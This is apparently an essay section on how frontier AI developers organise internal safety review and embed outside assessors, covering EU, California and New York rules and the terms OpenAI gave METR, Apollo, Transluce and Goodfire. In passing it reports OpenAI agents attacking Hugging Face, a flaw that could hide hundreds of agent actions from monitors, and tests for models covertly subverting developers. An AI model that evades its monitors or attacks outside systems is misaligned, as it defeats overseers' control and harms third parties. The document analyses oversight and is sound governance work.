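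In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe, large-scale risks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they assumed the duties it covers would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies (statement in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

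A developer that signs this chapter commits to describing in its safety framework who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks. Commitment 8 contains the detail:

- **Responsibility:** the developer allocates oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk. One way to satisfy this part includes giving monitoring to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or product development.
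- **Resources:** the people responsible get suitable staff, money, information and computing power.
- **Risk culture:** the developer promotes a healthy attitude to risk. Suggested signs include staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that encourage unbiased assessment, anonymous surveys about raising concerns, and no retaliation against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

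The parts on responsibility and resources are the firmest. The items under risk culture are examples of what a healthy culture might look like, so a developer need not adopt every one. The drafting experts thought existing law protected whistleblowers too little and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the Commission's AI Office, which opened one in November 2025.

California's Senate Bill 53 imposes binding duties on large developers but lets them decide much of what those duties require. A developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that it follows these processes. The law doesn't specify who the reviewer reports to or who can overrule her. A developer can face a civil penalty of up to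 $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own framework, so one that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's model, in which a developer must publish a framework and comply with it. It therefore also leaves the choice of internal reviewers mainly to the company.

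The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 comes closer to the arrangements in this section. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord has no legal force, so a reviewer whose employer ignored it could point to a broken promise but couldn't use the accord to make the company comply.

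### A team of six and a team of sixty

Rotation and separation need spare people. Suppose that a third of a safety team has the skills to review a model's hacking abilities, and that each of these people has an even chance of a tie that should rule them out, such as having helped to design the tests. In a team of six, only two have the skills, and the chance that neither is free of ties is:

(1/2)² = 25%

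In a team of 60, 20 people have the skills to review, and the chance that all 20 have ties is about one in a million if ties arise independently. In practice the chance would be higher, because specialists in the same field tend to work together.

The small team would have to bring in an outsider, accept a reviewer with a tie, or use someone who understands less. Accepting the tie may be best if the reviewer discloses it and an outsider checks her most important judgement, because a slightly partial expert can judge better than an impartial beginner.

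| Arrangement | Safety team of six | Safety team of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line and budget | The head of safety reports to a director, and the board protects one small budget | A separate unit has its own management and specialists |
| Rotation | Brings in an outsider for the riskiest decisions | Holds a lottery among qualified reviewers without close ties |
| Access to information | Direct access to logs, with reserved computing time | The same, with different levels of access for different reviewers |
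| Recorded dissent | Works well, but everyone can guess who wrote an anonymous comment | Works well, and the company can look for patterns over time |
| Internal audit | An outside firm does most of the work | An in-house team works with outside specialists |

A company can change its arrangements as it grows. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British online bank, which first outsourced its internal audit entirely, then used both its own staff and outsiders, and by 2024 had brought most of the work in-house. Outsourcing is quick to set up, but an AI developer that uses it must either show outsiders sensitive material or accept a shallower audit.

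Regulators often ask less of small organisations. The 2026 bank guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the European code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies. This is fairly sensible for banks, since a small bank usually has less to lose. But a small AI team with enough computing power can still build a dangerous model, so it may need more reviewers than it can afford.

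## Do outside assessors escape the same pressures?

A developer whose own reviewers all have ties to the author team can bring in an outsider. An outside assessor gets no salary or shares from the developer, doesn't hope for promotion there, and won't later need the author team's vote on her own project, so she has fewer reasons to soften her criticism. But she still depends on the developer, mainly because she needs its permission to examine an unreleased model.

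### What an outsider still needs from the developer

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to the magazine Mother Jones, the researchers at first had only two days on site, but OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure.

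Contracts can also limit what an assessor says. In its June report on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. That summer, METR and Redwood also looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

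Friendships and career hopes can put pressure on outside assessors too. An assessor has skills that developers want to hire for, and may have worked with their staff for years. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, had already done several joint projects with OpenAI before it became an embedded assessor there. Those projects probably taught Apollo a lot about OpenAI's models, but they may also have created the kind of tie that biased Spanish professors towards their co-authors.

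An outside assessor can have much more money at stake than its fee. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is now assessing OpenAI's training runs. The newsletter thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal might show that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners also know that a good relationship with OpenAI could be worth a lot of money.

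### What an audit lets an auditor conclude

Anthropic has a yearly outside compliance review, which checks whether it followed its own procedures. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor could confirm, for example, that Anthropic sent its employees' comments on a Risk Report to the chief executive. The auditor would have little room for leniency, because the company either sent the comments or didn't. But the auditor couldn't conclude from this that the comments were frank or that the model was safe.

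In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. The levels range from level 1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to level 4, continuous checking that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and his colleagues suggested level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

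At the lowest level, an auditor can say roughly that the evidence she saw supports the developer's claims. If the developer hid a bad test result, her conclusion could be wrong even if she did her job well. At each of the next two levels, she relies less on the developer's word, so she can say more about whether the evidence is complete. Only the highest level lets her reasonably conclude that she would have noticed a serious attempt to hide something. An auditor who softens her criticism undermines all four levels, because they describe what she can find out, not whether she will report it.

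### OpenAI's first four embedded assessors

Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessors to find risks that depend on a company's internal systems and habits, which nobody can judge by querying a finished model remotely. They recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access as employees doing similar work. They also recommend that a developer that refuses a request for information give the assessor its reasons.

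In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded assessors, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce.

The terms in the table come from OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' own statements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* add details about Apollo's agreement. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training. "Unconfirmed" means the parties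 may have settled the point without widely publicizing it.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Find out whether models covertly subvert their developers' intentions | Judge the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Monitor and debug training runs |
| Duration | Unconfirmed | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December | Unconfirmed |
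| Access to models | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | "Deep access", with details unconfirmed |
| Access to OpenAI's staff | Unconfirmed | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers who can provide context | Unconfirmed |
| Choice of the assessor's own staff | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI must approve them | Unconfirmed |
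| Payment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace | Unconfirmed |
| Publication | Unconfirmed | Two reports | One report, covering released models only | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Redaction | Unconfirmed | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | Unconfirmed |

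Transluce refuses payment, which removes one of the pressures that the researchers in Gujarat also removed by paying auditors centrally. But the Gujarat plants also lost the right to choose their auditors, whereas OpenAI chose all four assessors. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, though a developer could use them to keep out a stubborn critic.

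Goodfire's role looks closer to consultancy than to audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. This help may do more for safety than another report would. But it also makes Goodfire partly responsible for the training runs it is examining, so Goodfire would be an awkward choice if OpenAI later needed an independent judgment of those runs.

### How far the terms fall short of the pledge

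Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and the other assessors' terms don't seem to provide employee-level access either. Apollo, for example, can examine only the models, periods and claims that it has agreed on with OpenAI, which may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) had argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access and called the pilot an ambitious first step.

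METR also got less than it had proposed. In October it envisaged a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and said that outside experts studying an unreleased model should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code. OpenAI's agreement covers one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less expansive than METR's proposal. METR can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. The two have also tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

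In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can tell assessors about things they haven't asked about, and employees' messages might show doubts that never reached the review file. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over so much of what the assessors examine.

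Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. He couldn't see why they had to, since Altman had already promised them that access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The industry hasn't agreed on a standard, but drafts exist, including minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to document its pilot. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than what its chief executive promised.

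Confidentiality is a better reason for limiting access. Developers worry that an assessor will carry secrets to a competitor, perhaps unintentionally, and Slack contains many secrets unrelated to safety. Precautions can reduce this risk. In the summer exercise on monitoring, OpenAI accompanied the assessors on site and gave them devices that never left the building. With protections like these, OpenAI could probably let assessors see more of its code and records than it has, even if it still withheld Slack.

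The terms have improved in one respect since the summer. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Readers who know that something is missing can at least treat the conclusions with more caution.

### If an employee wants to talk to an assessor

An internal reviewer who held back a criticism could admit it to an embedded assessor. Suppose Ruth, the invented reviewer who needed the author team's engineers, worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell Apollo that she had called weak tests adequate. If she weren't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, and OpenAI would then know that she had approached an outsider.

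If OpenAI has approved Ruth, she can talk to Apollo, but Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it works badly for soft criticism, because Ruth may be the only source for what she privately thought of the tests. Since part of the dispute over the October dismissals concerned contacts with outside safety organisations, she might well decide not to share such criticism at all.

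### Before the decision or after it

None of the published terms gives assessors a veto or requires their sign-off, so they can only influence a decision through other people. The quickest way is to tell the engineers about a problem. In the summer exercise, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, though the assessors hadn't verified the fixes.

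Transluce could also affect a release through OpenAI's board. It will send its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise disagreements about access or redactions with the committee directly. The committee can reportedly delay a release, so it could act on a finding that reached it in time. But Transluce's pilot will last until about mid-January, and OpenAI hasn't promised to hold any model until then. If OpenAI released one in December, Transluce could only report on it afterwards.

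OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release models. This may be more useful here because it comes closer to examining sign-off than any of the four current pilots. As thezvi pointed out, none of those pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding assessors may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose that one senior employee be accountable for responding to the findings, that serious unresolved concerns go to the board, and that the developer publish which recommendations it accepts. The developer would still make the decision, but the public could see when it had not accepted the assessor's recommendations.

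Publication can also come too late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. This is normal and sensible for a security hole, since publishing it early would help attackers. But if assessors found that OpenAI's alignment tests were weak, a delay would mainly protect OpenAI's reputation, and the model might be on sale by the time anyone read about it.

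### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic hosted an embedded assessor before OpenAI did. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Amodei committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement in September. In November, METR published an assessment of how much using AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but it isn't clear whether this was part of that arrangement.

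As of the start of December, Anthropic doesn't seem to have published terms for continuing embedded assessments. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have supported the idea in general terms, but neither company seems to have named assessors. So OpenAI has drawn most of the criticism, partly because it and its assessors published enough detail to criticise.

### Would an assessor hold back to be invited again?

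Transluce has the clearest reason to worry about whether its access will be renewed. It will write its first report while the details of the larger 2027 assessment are still undecided, and OpenAI can read a draft before deciding how much access to offer. Transluce's staff can notice this even if nobody at OpenAI makes a threat.

In the one-way version of the forbearance game, a loss of about 2.2 per meeting was enough to keep a reviewer quiet if she needed the author team in one round out of ten. With the same invented numbers, a loss of about 0.22 per meeting would be enough to silence an assessor who deals with one developer in every round. Having other developers to assess would reduce this pressure, but only a few companies build frontier models.

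An outside assessor may also have more to gain from candour than an employee. Her reputation depends on finding things that the developer missed, and a report that later proved too favourable could ruin it. Retaliation against her is also harder to hide. People would notice if OpenAI stopped working with METR, whereas an author team can answer a colleague's messages slowly without drawing attention.

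There is no public evidence that an embedded assessor has softened a finding to keep its access. METR's experience is slight evidence to the contrary. It published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI still chose it in November. But this doesn't show that METR wrote everything it thought, and OpenAI gave METR a narrower task than METR had asked for. OpenAI may have done this to protect secrets or because it didn't want METR to look more widely.

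Dependence might affect which questions an assessor proposes more than how it words the answers. An assessor that expects a refusal may never ask to see the records of a disputed launch, yet its report on the questions it did ask could be completely candid. Transluce's promise to disclose declined requests wouldn't reveal requests it never made. The Safety and Security Committee could compare Transluce's full findings with the public version and see what OpenAI had removed, but not what Transluce had decided to leave out.
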